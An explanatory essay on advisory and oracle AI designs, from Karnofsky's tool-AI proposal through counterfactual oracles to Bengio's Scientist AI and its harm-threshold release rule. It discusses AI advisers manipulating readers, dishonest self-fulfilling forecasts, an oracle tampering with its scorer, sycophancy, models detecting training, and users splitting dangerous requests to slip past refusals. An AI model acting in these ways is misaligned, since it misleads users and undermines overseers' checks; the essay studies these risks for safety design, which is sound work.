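Karnofsky was responding to the Singularity Institute's plan to work out a safe goal in theory and then build an immensely powerful agent to pursue it. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. He argued that complex plans usually fail unless people can try them, see what happens and correct them. Nobody could do that with an agent that could reshape the world as soon as someone switched it on.

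He made four claims for an advisory system instead:

- Programmers can separate choosing an action from executing it, and leave out the code that executes it.
- A program that only displays its scores has no reason to deceive anyone.
- People can inspect and test a plan before they act on it.
- A capable adviser could help solve the remaining problems of building a safe agent, perhaps well enough to make all earlier work on them obsolete.

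Karnofsky described the procedure in a comment under Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. His example was AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent. A programmer would write software that calculates AIXI's best policy, prints it in readable form and answers questions about its effects, but cannot carry it out. If the policy looked destructive, the programmer would adjust the scoring rule and rerun the calculation. People would carry out the policies that looked safe and automate more only after a long run of good results.

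Tallinn doubted that the calculation itself would be harmless. In the Karnofsky and Tallinn emails, he asked what a very capable system would do if it were given an extremely hard question, such as a famous open problem in mathematics, and taking over more computers would help to answer it. Karnofsky replied that a system can predict the effects of an action without performing it, as people do whenever they think ahead. In his 2012 post, he added that a program that needed more data could report what to collect and why, instead of collecting it.

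The claim about separating choice from execution holds up well, because engineers can enforce the separation from outside the program by limiting the machines and networks it can reach. But a report still has effects through the people who read it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) points out that a question-answering system affects the world only through its answers, and that the effect of giving an answer can make an otherwise correct answer wrong.

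### What "show the user a plan" leaves out

Yudkowsky thought that advisory AI sounded safe mainly because Karnofsky had described it in ordinary English. Karnofsky's pseudocode relied on the program being able to understand what the user wanted, model the world well enough to predict consequences, search for plans, and explain its chosen plan to the user. Nobody had explained how to build any of these four parts.

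The pseudocode searches by trying every possible action, which is feasible for choosing among three routes to the airport but not for curing a disease. Yudkowsky compared the problem to a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, yet it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20. A planner has to use shortcuts, and these affect its answer too, so someone who has approved the scoring rule has checked only part of what determines the plan.

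To explain a plan well, a program also needs information about what matters to the user. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which would destroy her music collection. A program with no information about the value of music might not mention the difference. It might also recommend a way to free up computer storage without mentioning that this would overwrite everyone's music. Listing every consequence would not help, because the list would never end. An agent needs much the same information about what its user cares about to act well.

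Karnofsky answered that software developers had dealt with such problems many times. He couldn't have made sense of the raw calculations inside Google Maps, but its route map showed him what to expect. Yudkowsky thought the comparison too easy and pointed to the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict which films people would like. That entry blended 107 algorithms and was much harder to explain. Karnofsky suspected that even the Netflix team had good ways of seeing why their program recommended a film.

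The route map works because its designers know in advance what drivers care about, such as time, distance and tolls. Nobody could write a similar list for a plan to reorganise a health service. Karnofsky's examples are therefore good evidence about narrow tasks but weak evidence about the general adviser he had in mind. Language models can now explain almost any plan in fluent prose, but those explanations can still be incomplete.

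### Three ways to reward an adviser

An adviser that composes its own explanations needs a standard for judging which explanations are good. Yudkowsky used an example from a reader's comment to show how hard it is to choose one. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The adviser replies that the patient will die soon whatever they do, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and takes their own life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

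If the designer rewards accurate predictions, this answer earns a high score, because the patient did die soon. The prediction came true partly because the patient believed it.

If the designer rewards good outcomes instead, the adviser can score well by lying. Telling a patient that a mild illness is deadly may get them to take their medicine, while a truthful answer might not. But the patient could no longer use the adviser's statements to make an independent decision, so any mistake in the adviser's definition of a good outcome would go uncorrected.

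Rewarding software for a patient's satisfaction with its advice favours whatever answer pleases the patient most, which might be false reassurance that no treatment is needed. Yudkowsky's example was an adviser that persuades people to take drugs because the drugs make them happy.

Yudkowsky didn't claim that any one of these failures was certain, and a designer could combine the rewards and penalise known tricks. But each failure arises because the score depends on what happens after someone reads the answer. Karnofsky's program doesn't have this feature, because a fixed routine displays its result regardless of the effect.

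The claim that an adviser has no reason to deceive is right about a program like Google Maps, but it is much weaker for language models because they are trained on human ratings. Bengio and colleagues try to avoid this kind of training with Scientist AI, their design for a predictor without goals.

### Plans that nobody can check

People can check a plan only if they can understand it. Yudkowsky gave the example of Deep Blue recommending a pawn move, where the full answer to "Why?" is a tree of billions of possible continuations. An advisory program might also propose a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, and no one could tell by reading the sequence whether the protein would fold as promised. Requiring understandable plans brings back the problem of rewards, because the program might then look for explanations that are merely convincing.

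However, Karnofsky's proposal doesn't depend entirely on people understanding the advice. A laboratory can make the protein and test it on cells, then on animals, then on a few patients, without following the reasoning that led to it. This works only if people can carry out a small part of the plan first and any harm shows up quickly, so it doesn't work for a plan whose decisive step is large and irreversible, or for one that causes harm only decades later.

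Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Tools versus agents* that nearly all the difficulty lies in the summary a program gives of its plan. A dangerous plan would consist of ordinary steps, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, with nothing labelled "kill all humans". The reader would depend on the program's account of where those steps led. If the program rates summaries by whether people later agree with them, a plan that changes what people think can also pass. If the designers write a supposedly objective standard but forget, say, people's freedom to run their own lives, the summary can leave that out too.

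Armstrong also explained that people can't easily correct the summaries by comparing them, because they don't know what the underlying plans contain and so can't tell which summary describes its plan better. Training on small problems with known answers helps, but doesn't guarantee good summaries of plans that affect everyone. He thought the best available safeguard was to spot-check the summaries.

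Armstrong saw one advantage of advisory AI over an agent. If a plan called for killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, an agent could carry on, whereas people would stop after the first victims. But a good planner would predict this and give the plan a low score. The highest-scoring plans would be those that people keep following, either because the plans are good or because the harm appears too late. This needs no hostile intention, since it follows from predicting outcomes accurately. One reader replied that this selection could make plans more reasonable, because people would refuse the obviously terrible ones. Armstrong concluded that advisory AI was only slightly safer than a free agent.

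The hope that an adviser could solve the remaining safety problems also depends on whether people can check its advice. Yudkowsky noted that someone could ask an AI what kind of AI to build, but would then need to know whether the answer was right. Parts of the work are easier to check than to do. Researchers can run a formal proof through a proof checker, confirm a reported bug in code, or try a training method on a small model. Karnofsky's claim is plausible for problems like these, but it is least convincing on what goal a powerful agent should have, because no comparable test exists for the answer.

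### Predictions that change what they predict

Even an adviser that hides nothing can do harm if its predictions influence events. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. Its main example is a bank that charges a loan applicant a higher interest rate because it considers them likely to default. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so default becomes more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted event less likely, as when a traffic forecast warns of a jam and drivers avoid the road.

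*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes predictions as influencing the outcome whenever they concern people. That is a little overstated, since somebody has to act on the prediction first, but it covers most of the questions people would want to ask a very capable adviser. Sometimes the influence is intended, as when a doctor predicts a heart attack in order to prevent it and is glad when the prediction turns out wrong.

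A self-fulfilling forecast can be harder to recognise as a mistake, because events confirm it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high figure withdraw their savings, and their withdrawals make a run more likely. If the newspaper publishes a probability *p*, the chance of a run in their example becomes:

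```
q = p - 1.5 * (p - 0.1) * (p - 0.6) * (p - 0.9)
```

Suppose the newspaper publishes 30%. The three brackets are then 0.2, -0.3 and -0.6, which multiply to 0.036. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.054, so the chance of a run is 0.3 - 0.054, or 24.6%, which is lower than the forecast. The table shows other forecasts and their expected squared error, a common measure of accuracy. The squared error is (1 - *p*)² if there is a run and *p*² if there isn't, so its expected value is *q*(1 - *p*)² + (1 - *q*)*p*².

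| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Three forecasts are exactly right once people have read them: 10%, 60% and 90%. An honest adviser could publish any of them, though depositors would much prefer 10%. The expected squared error is the same for 10% and 90%, and higher for 60%, because nearly certain outcomes are easier to predict.

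Announcing that a run is certain gives the lowest expected error. This forecast is slightly dishonest, since the true chance is 94.6%, and it is also the one most likely to destroy the bank. An adviser that chose its forecasts only to maximise its accuracy score would publish it, even if it had no aim of harming the bank.

The formula is invented, and the result assumes that the adviser knows how readers will react. But Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the problem extends beyond squared error to every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which honesty earns the best expected score as long as forecasts don't affect outcomes. For each such rule, there are cases where a dishonest forecast scores better once forecasts do affect outcomes. With two possible outcomes, a designer can choose a rule that keeps the dishonesty as small as desired, but that rule makes accuracy matter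 far more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee that the dishonesty stays as small as the designer wants.

Asking a narrower question partly helps. An adviser could forecast the chance of a run if the central bank guarantees deposits, and separately if it doesn't. If the forecast affects the bank only through the central bank's decision, publishing it won't change either probability. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that conditions of this kind ensure a correct forecast exists. They also prove that the usual scoring rules may still fail to reward it, and give two ways to avoid this problem.

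How developers train the adviser also matters. They can repeatedly adjust it to match what happened last time, instead of rewarding it for how well each published forecast eventually scores. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% leads to a 47.6% chance of a run, so the next forecast is 47.6%, and the forecasts gradually fall to 10%. A first forecast of 70% leads to a 71.8% chance, and the forecasts climb to 90%. Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast that needs no further adjustment performatively stable. They proved that retraining reaches a stable forecast if outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecasts and the measure of error has a suitable shape.

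A stable forecast is honest, and the training does not favour a bank run for the sake of a better score. This is better than the adviser that announces certain disaster. But whether the bank survives still depends on where the forecasts happened to start, so honest forecasts in the newspaper would not be enough to protect depositors.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes removing the incentive to influence people by using a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody sees its answer. The paper deliberately assumes the worst case, an oracle intelligent enough to talk its way out of any confinement and rewarded if it does.

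Someone asks the oracle a question with a measurable answer, such as a company's profit next year. The oracle produces its answer, and a random process then decides what to do with it. Usually, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer. Occasionally an "erasure" occurs. The system hides the answer from everyone, an automatic scorer waits until the true figure is known, and the oracle receives a reward for accuracy:

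```
reward = I * S(F, o)

I = 1 if there is an erasure, otherwise 0
F = the true figure
o = the oracle's answer
S = a proper scoring rule
```

The oracle gains nothing by manipulating a reader, because its reward is always zero when someone reads the forecast. Its best answer is the expected value of *F* given an erasure, meaning what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Suppose the bank has a 12% chance of a run when no forecast is published. The oracle reports 12%, and publishing that figure lowers the chance to 10.9%. The forecast is then off by about one percentage point, a small error to accept in order to avoid the adviser that announces certain disaster.

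The error can be much larger. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 and the network published a prediction of 6, the company made 7.8. The network would have had to predict 10.5 to be right, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. It learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody read its predictions, but its published predictions stayed wrong however long it trained.

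This is a drawback for investors but an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out wrong because they took precautions. A city that asks whether a bridge will collapse wants to know what would happen if nobody repaired it, and the counterfactual oracle is rewarded for answering that question.

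Other limits are harder to turn into benefits. The operators must specify each question precisely enough for a machine to score the answer. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, they must test the treatment whenever the oracle's answer is erased unread. They also mustn't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict the effects of the second one's answer.

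Erasures also have to be rare for the oracle to be useful, which makes learning slow. If the system erases one answer in a thousand, collecting 5,000 scored examples takes five million questions. In the discussion thread *problems with counterfactual oracles*, participants suggested training the oracle beforehand and using erasures only to keep it up to date. The 2021 design loses no real answers because the erasures happen only inside the model that the oracle uses for planning.

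One concern in the same thread is that the automatic scorer might not withstand a superintelligent system. An oracle might earn a perfect reward by altering the scorer to match its answer. People couldn't detect this by reading the answer, because the design forbids them to read it. The oracle must also care only about the current question. If it valued the success of later copies, it could use an unrewarded answer to help them. The design removes one motive for manipulation, but engineers must still secure the scorer and rule out longer-term aims.

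A stranger objection came up in 2019, when Armstrong's post *Contest* offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. One entrant suggested asking it to predict the most useful message that people would write to their past selves after a week of silence from the oracle. The same entrant pointed out that if a hostile AI took control during that week, it would write the message, and an accurate oracle would reproduce the text for the people consulting it. Predicting only measurable figures avoids most of this risk, but gives up much of the help that Karnofsky hoped for.

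As an alternative, Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed an oracle that can only choose from a short list of answers already judged safe. This leaves it little room to persuade, but its answers can still be self-fulfilling. If it names the share that will rise most, investors may buy that share and drive up the price.

### How far current advice steers people

So many people already ask language models for advice that researchers can measure whether it changes what they think and do. The largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), included 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to persuade made them up to 27% more so. Both had a larger effect than tailoring the arguments to the individual or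 using a larger model.

The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. The models persuaded people largely by supplying a lot of information quickly, some of it false. A reader who takes a lot of detail as a sign of reliability will therefore sometimes trust the worse source. This supports Yudkowsky's warning about rewarding an adviser for its effect on the user, since training models to persuade made their advice less truthful.

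Flattery fits his example of rewarding satisfaction. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with its users too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people who discussed a personal conflict with such a model became less willing to repair the conflict. Yet they rated the model's answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its models on ratings or return visits could therefore reward flattery without intending to.

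The sycophantic answers were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. This is an everyday version of Armstrong's problem with summaries. Advice that contains no false statements can still lead the user to a worse decision because of what it leaves out.

Repeated use may also change people's preferences. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers assigned people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Emotional support made up 43% of the conversations in the personal group and about 10% in the open-ended group. The study found that this support changed whom people preferred to turn to with personal problems, even when they had not chosen to receive it. The chatbot did not have to give advice about that choice to influence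 it.

Advice can also influence people who never see it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before they saw a doctor. The patients arrived with different information and made different requests, which changed some doctors' decisions. The doctors did not treat their other patients differently, so they apparently responded to the requests without changing their general practice. Patients with the chatbot were less satisfied with their consultations and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. The researchers did not judge whether the patients were better or worse off overall.

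Advice had less influence in a November 2026 experiment where money was at stake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that supplies mosquito nets. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. The 572 people in the final sample preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither kind changed how much they chose to give.

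The evidence that advice changes beliefs and intentions is stronger than the evidence that it changes decisions that require people to give something up. One conversation about a donation is also a modest test compared with months of advice on health or work. None of these experiments tested whether a model was steering people towards a goal of its own, but they show that an adviser without such a goal can still influence people if its training rewards answers that persuade or please.

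### An honest adviser in the wrong hands

A perfectly honest and accurate adviser would still be dangerous, because it would help whoever was using it. In May 2011, Karnofsky himself wrote in his emails with Tallinn that a program which only printed predictions would be "an enormously dangerous entity" if it predicted as well as he imagined. He worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about Tallinn's concern, that someone would connect it to a program with a harmful goal.

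Tallinn agreed that the risk of misuse, through malice or a programming mistake, was too high to call such a system safe. Karnofsky thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user, particularly one who let others impose checks and balances. He was less confident about who would have one first. A user with even a day's lead could ask for new weapons and use them to stop everyone else, and he thought the first reckless and unethical person to switch on such a system would probably win.

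Karnofsky's safety case offers little protection against users who intend harm. Leaving out the code for execution doesn't stop them from carrying out the plan by hand. They will inspect and test the plan too, but to make sure it works. Honest software makes the problem worse, because a poisoner gains more from a reliable adviser than from one that makes things up.

Developers can train an adviser to refuse dangerous requests, but it then has to work out what the user is trying to achieve, which is the first of the parts Yudkowsky found missing from the pseudocode. A careful user can hide the aim by splitting a project into questions that each look harmless, and someone with a copy of the model may be able to train the refusals away. The user's own review of the answers cannot prevent misuse, so prevention also depends on who can obtain the adviser and who else can see what they ask it.

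## Scientist AI, a design for a predictor without goals

Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that an oracle would manipulate its readers for a reward, so they designed its rewards so that manipulation would earn nothing. Scientist AI is a plan to train a very capable model that has no motive to manipulate people. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it.

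Scientist AI is built around a *predictor*, a model that does nothing but output probabilities for statements. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argued that an agent is dangerous only if it combines intelligence, goals and the power to act, so Scientist AI is designed to be intelligent but to have no goals and limited power to act. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the design in three stages. A program rewrites the source material, a model learns to estimate how probable statements are given that material, and an outer program determines whether to release each estimate.

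The 2026 paper attributes unintended goals to two features of current training. Models learn to imitate text by people, who have goals such as staying alive, and developers then reward answers based on how human raters react. Scientist AI is meant to avoid the imitation by rewriting the sources and the reward by restricting how the model learns.

### Separating claims from facts

Language models learn from text in which measurements, lies, jokes and opinions look much the same. LawZero wants to label every record before training, a step it calls contextualisation. The factual form, which presents a statement as true, is only for direct measurements, proven results and the outputs of programs that somebody has run. Everything else is recorded as something someone said, with its source, place of publication and date.

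| Source | Record used for training |
|---|---|
| Temperature measurements | Zagreb's average temperature in 2024 was 55.9°F |
| A Flat Earth Society web page | In 2025 the Flat Earth Society claimed that the Earth accelerates upwards |
| "Hello!" | Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!" |
| "Red is the best color" | Yoshua Bengio said "Red is the best color" |

The predictor then has to work out which claims are true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drug has a 20% chance of working. Its maker would announce success 95% of the time if the drug worked and 80% of the time if it didn't. For an independent laboratory, the figures are 90% and 10%. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the drug works after each announcement:

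```
maker announces success:       0.2*0.95 / (0.2*0.95 + 0.8*0.80) = 23%
laboratory announces success:  0.2*0.90 / (0.2*0.90 + 0.8*0.10) = 69%
```

The maker's announcement hardly changes the estimate because the maker would probably have announced success anyway. A model trained only to continue text might repeat the announcement.

To encourage this kind of inference, Bengio and colleagues require training to include "x is true" among the possible explanations whenever a record shows someone claiming x. They expect the model to rely on such explanations because a single fact can account for thousands of reports by different people in different languages. They describe this expectation as an assumption that still needs testing.

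The design depends on the rewriting, but the 2026 paper only lists requirements for it and gives no algorithm. It is often unclear whether a statement should count as a fact or a claim. A table of temperatures in a journal is a measurement, but it is also somebody's report of one. The paper gives the Earth's orbit around the Sun as an example of a fact, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* does the same with the link between smoking and lung cancer. Neither is a direct measurement or a mathematical proof, and elsewhere the paper treats published scientific theories as claims. An automatic process would have to decide millions of such cases, and the predictor could not correct a false claim labelled as a fact in the data.

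### Estimating whether a statement is true

A user gives the trained predictor a statement, with or without conditions, and it returns a probability. In LawZero's example, the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 gets 0.05. Language models also calculate probabilities, but for the next piece of text, so a popular myth can get a high probability despite being false.

In the paper's notation, *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the predictor's probability for statement *y* if *x* is true. Training pushes it towards *P_n*(*y* | *x*), the Bayesian posterior, which an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from broad initial assumptions and updating them on all *n* records. The measure of error used in training is zero only when *Q* and *P_n* match on every question.

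The paper calls a predictor honest if it approximates this posterior and nothing else influences its answers. An honest predictor can still be wrong, because the records may be too few or misleading and because nobody has the computing power to calculate the posterior exactly.

For harder questions, a second model called the Explainer generates intermediate statements, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. Suppose someone asks whether a bridge will close next year, and the Explainer generates the statement "the bridge's cables are corroded." If the predictor gives corrosion a 30% chance, and closure a 60% chance with corrosion and 5% without, the answer is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 21.5%. The user can see that the answer depends mainly on the cables and have someone inspect them. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the general approach as a generator that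 supplies creative ideas and a neutral estimator that evaluates them.

### Training without feedback from consequences

Training is *consequence-invariant* if the effects of deploying an answer never feed back as reward. This applies to the measure of error, the way training adjusts the model, and the choice between saved versions of the model.

Developers who follow this rule cannot train the predictor on users' ratings or on whether its advice worked out well. They also cannot keep whichever version forecast best after release, because it may have done so by influencing events. LawZero compares such a predictor to a Brazil footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then loses on purpose. Developers can use observations made after release only as ordinary records in a larger dataset for training a later predictor.

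Training scores Scientist AI's predictor against records that existed before the predictor gave any answers. Predicting that a bank run is certain could help cause one, but that would not raise its score. Training therefore does not reward the predictor for steering events, though a tendency to steer could still arise by accident.

When asked, the predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers by treating their publication as an outside action. When several forecasts would each be correct once published, as 10%, 60% and 90% were for the bank, the outer program selects one by an explicit rule, such as choosing the one with the least predicted harm. The system then influences whether the bank survives, but it does so by a rule that people can read and change.

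The paper also defines consequence-invariance mathematically. The definition uses a relabelling of future events that swaps each possible future with one that was equally likely under the initial assumptions and leaves the past unchanged. Consequence-invariant training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike, so the training cannot favour one of two equally likely futures.

An example in the paper shows what this would prevent. A point moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor publishes a chance between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true chance. A predictor could steer the point towards +10 by publishing 75% whenever the point was below +10 and 25% whenever it was above. All these forecasts would be accurate, so checking their accuracy would never reveal the steering.

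Left and right are interchangeable in this example, so a consequence-invariant predictor must treat them as mirror images. If it publishes 75% at +5, it must publish 25% at −5, which moves the point away from +10. But it could still steer the point towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real situation has. They require only the training process to be consequence-invariant, because a partly trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

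A company could find the rule hard to follow. If it withdrew a version because customers disliked its answers and kept one they liked, it would be selecting predictors by their consequences, even if the training code never used a rating.

### Deciding what to release

The outer program, which LawZero calls the scaffold, handles everything that involves a choice. Before it releases an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if it releases the answer and if it stays silent. It then compares the two probabilities using log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't.

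Suppose the predicted chance of harm is 0.1% when the program is silent and 1% when it answers:

```
silent:      ln(0.001 / 0.999) = -6.91
answering:   ln(0.010 / 0.990) = -4.60
rise:        -4.60 - (-6.91)   =  2.31

rule:        withhold the answer if the rise is at or above the threshold
```

With a threshold of 1, the program withholds this answer. The table applies the same threshold to other cases.

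| Chance of harm if silent | Chance of harm if answering | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 2.30 | Withhold |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | Release |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.31 | Withhold |
| 10% | 20% | 0.81 | Release |
| 50% | 70% | 0.85 | Release |

A threshold of 1 allows an answer to multiply the odds of harm by up to about 2.7, however high they already are. The program would therefore withhold an answer that raises the probability of harm by nine in a million but release one that raises it by twenty in a hundred. Being strict about rare events makes sense if the harm is a catastrophe. For more common harms, designers would probably want to limit the added probability as well.

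LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. The outer program returns "noprediction" instead of a number.

A user may still learn something from the refusal. If the program answers when a recipe would fail and refuses when it might work, a poisoner can try several recipes and keep the ones it refuses to discuss. An accurate predictor would count this leak as part of the risk of staying silent. But the rule uses only the difference between the risk of answering and the risk of silence, so a higher risk from silence makes the program more likely to answer.

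The rule also assumes that not answering is the safe choice. That is reasonable when someone asks for a toxin recipe, but not when a hospital urgently needs to know whether an antidote will work. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis.

Many small risks can add up to a large one. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.9 would all pass a threshold of 1. If their effects added up, they would raise the log-odds from −6.91 to 2.09, and the chance of harm from 0.1% to 89%. A user could exploit this by splitting a dangerous project into smaller questions. The outer program can include earlier questions when it estimates the risk. The paper also sets a second limit, *A_safe*, on the total rise over the whole period of use, but leaves open how to set the threshold for single answers so that the total stays below that limit.

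The same comparison works for actions that another AI system proposes. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Scientist AI will first be used to estimate the risk of actions by systems such as Claude and Gemini and to block those above a threshold. Claude Code's classifier already blocks risky commands. LawZero argues that its predictor should replace such classifiers because it would have no goals of its own that could distort the estimates.

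### The bound on dangerous predictors

The paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor despite all this. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it with the release rule would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than *A_safe*, compared with never answering at all. Let:

- *R_shell* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialised predictors with about the same training error;
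- *C_bad* be the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share within such a group.

Then, at every step *t* of training:

```
chance that the predictor at step t is dangerous  <=  C_bad * R_shell
```

If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous in any group, and training could multiply that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof groups predictors by their training error, shows that the dangerous share of each group is at most *C_bad* × *R_shell*, and averages over the groups. It is harder to show that *C_bad* and *R_shell* are small.

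Bengio and colleagues argue that *R_shell* is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor monitors a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10000, or one in 10^20000. They expect *C_bad* to be small because consequence-invariant training does not push directly towards the dangerous predictors.

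The paper stresses that the theorem doesn't assume independent errors, which matters because neural networks' errors aren't independent. A predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could approve all 10,000 messages because of that one mistake. If 1% of predictors shared it, the share of dangerous predictors would be 1% rather than one in 10^20000. The bound could still hold, but the chatbot calculation is very weak evidence for it.

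Nobody can currently calculate either number. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that *R_shell* is small, but finding none would not prove it. Researchers couldn't count the dangerous share directly by randomly initialising networks, because almost none of those networks would predict well enough to include.

The safety case also assumes that nobody chose the data or the initial assumptions to cause harm, that training gives enough weight to questions about safety, and that the ideal posterior *P_n* is itself safe to use with the release rule over the whole period. Designers must specify which harm to avoid. According to the paper, a specification able to withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own, but this design can work with an imperfect one.

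An appendix gives a simpler result for readers who doubt that *C_bad* is small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches *P_n*, so it becomes safe if *P_n* is. That result does not apply to the imperfect predictors people would actually use.

The bound does not cover honest errors caused by too little data or computing power. Since the paper uses *P_n* to measure harm, a predictor can count as safe even if it misses a real hazard that the data gave no reason to expect. The bound also does not cover harm caused by people who misuse an honest predictor or by agents that developers build on top of it. In an April 2026 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio told Robert Wiblin that a small group using AI to seize power is now probably a greater danger than accidental loss of control, and that technical safety is not enough to prevent such a seizure.

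### Whether goals could still emerge

Even if training never rewards steering, a network might develop a goal as a side effect of learning to predict. The predictor has to model people who plan, bargain and lie, so it needs some internal machinery for working out how to reach a goal. Training might accidentally connect that machinery to the predictor's own answers. A goal would also produce coordinated errors, which seem very unlikely if each error arises separately.

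Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal would have to affect the answers to do harm. It would then either appear in the Explainer's statements, where people could find it, or cause errors that training penalises. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. But a predictor could do harm by being wrong on only a few important questions, and a few errors hardly affect an average over an enormous number of questions. The paper therefore requires training to give safety questions a minimum weight.

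A related difficulty is getting a model to report what it has learned, since it may not be able to put its most useful internal information into words. The paper describes its design as only a partial solution. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, claims that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. That would help someone reading its confident answers. It would help less if the predictor were monitoring an agent, because the predictor could still give a harmful action a low risk estimate if the relevant knowledge didn't reach that estimate.

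The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that the project would run into the same alignment failures as agents, and that the method falls short in both theory and practice. It also questions how an AI could predict the world without modelling itself. The 2026 design partly addresses this question by letting the predictor model the effects of its own published answers. Experiments are needed to determine whether training can avoid the same failures, and the paper reports none.

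### Gathering data without training the predictor to act

Critics expect a passive predictor to do worse than systems that search, test and ask questions, just as a scientist who could only read would learn less than one who could run experiments. The 2026 paper argues that a passive predictor can be part of a system that gathers data actively. People or the outer program can search databases, run simulations and order experiments, then give the predictor the results as extra information for the question at hand.

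Suppose the predictor gives a drug a 50% chance of working, and the laboratory can run only one of two tests. A test that is right 90% of the time would move the estimate to 90% or 10%, while one that is right 60% of the time would move it only to 60% or 40%. The outer program can calculate that the first test removes about 0.53 bits of uncertainty and the second only 0.03, and recommend the first. The predictor supplies the probabilities for this calculation but receives no reward for the choice.

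For this arrangement, the paper requires new documents to go through the same rewriting as the original data. If a learned component chooses which searches or tests to run, it must be judged by how much it improves predictions, not by its effect on the world. The paper also bars developers from training the predictor itself on the results of its own interactions, because that would bring back the feedback that the design excludes.

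Aiming for better predictions can also be dangerous, because a component rewarded for reducing uncertainty might take over more computers, as Tallinn worried. The outer program would have to check each proposed search or experiment for harm, as it does with answers. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of such a system to later work. They have shown that active data gathering is compatible with a passive predictor, but not that the combination is safe or that it would perform as well as agents.

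### Evidence, cost and timing

LawZero has not yet published a test of a working Scientist AI predictor. The research it lists includes an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity on one sentence, by blanking out parts of that activity or adding random noise. The models could identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to tell when it is in training and behave differently. This supports LawZero's worries about current models but doesn't show that Scientist AI works.

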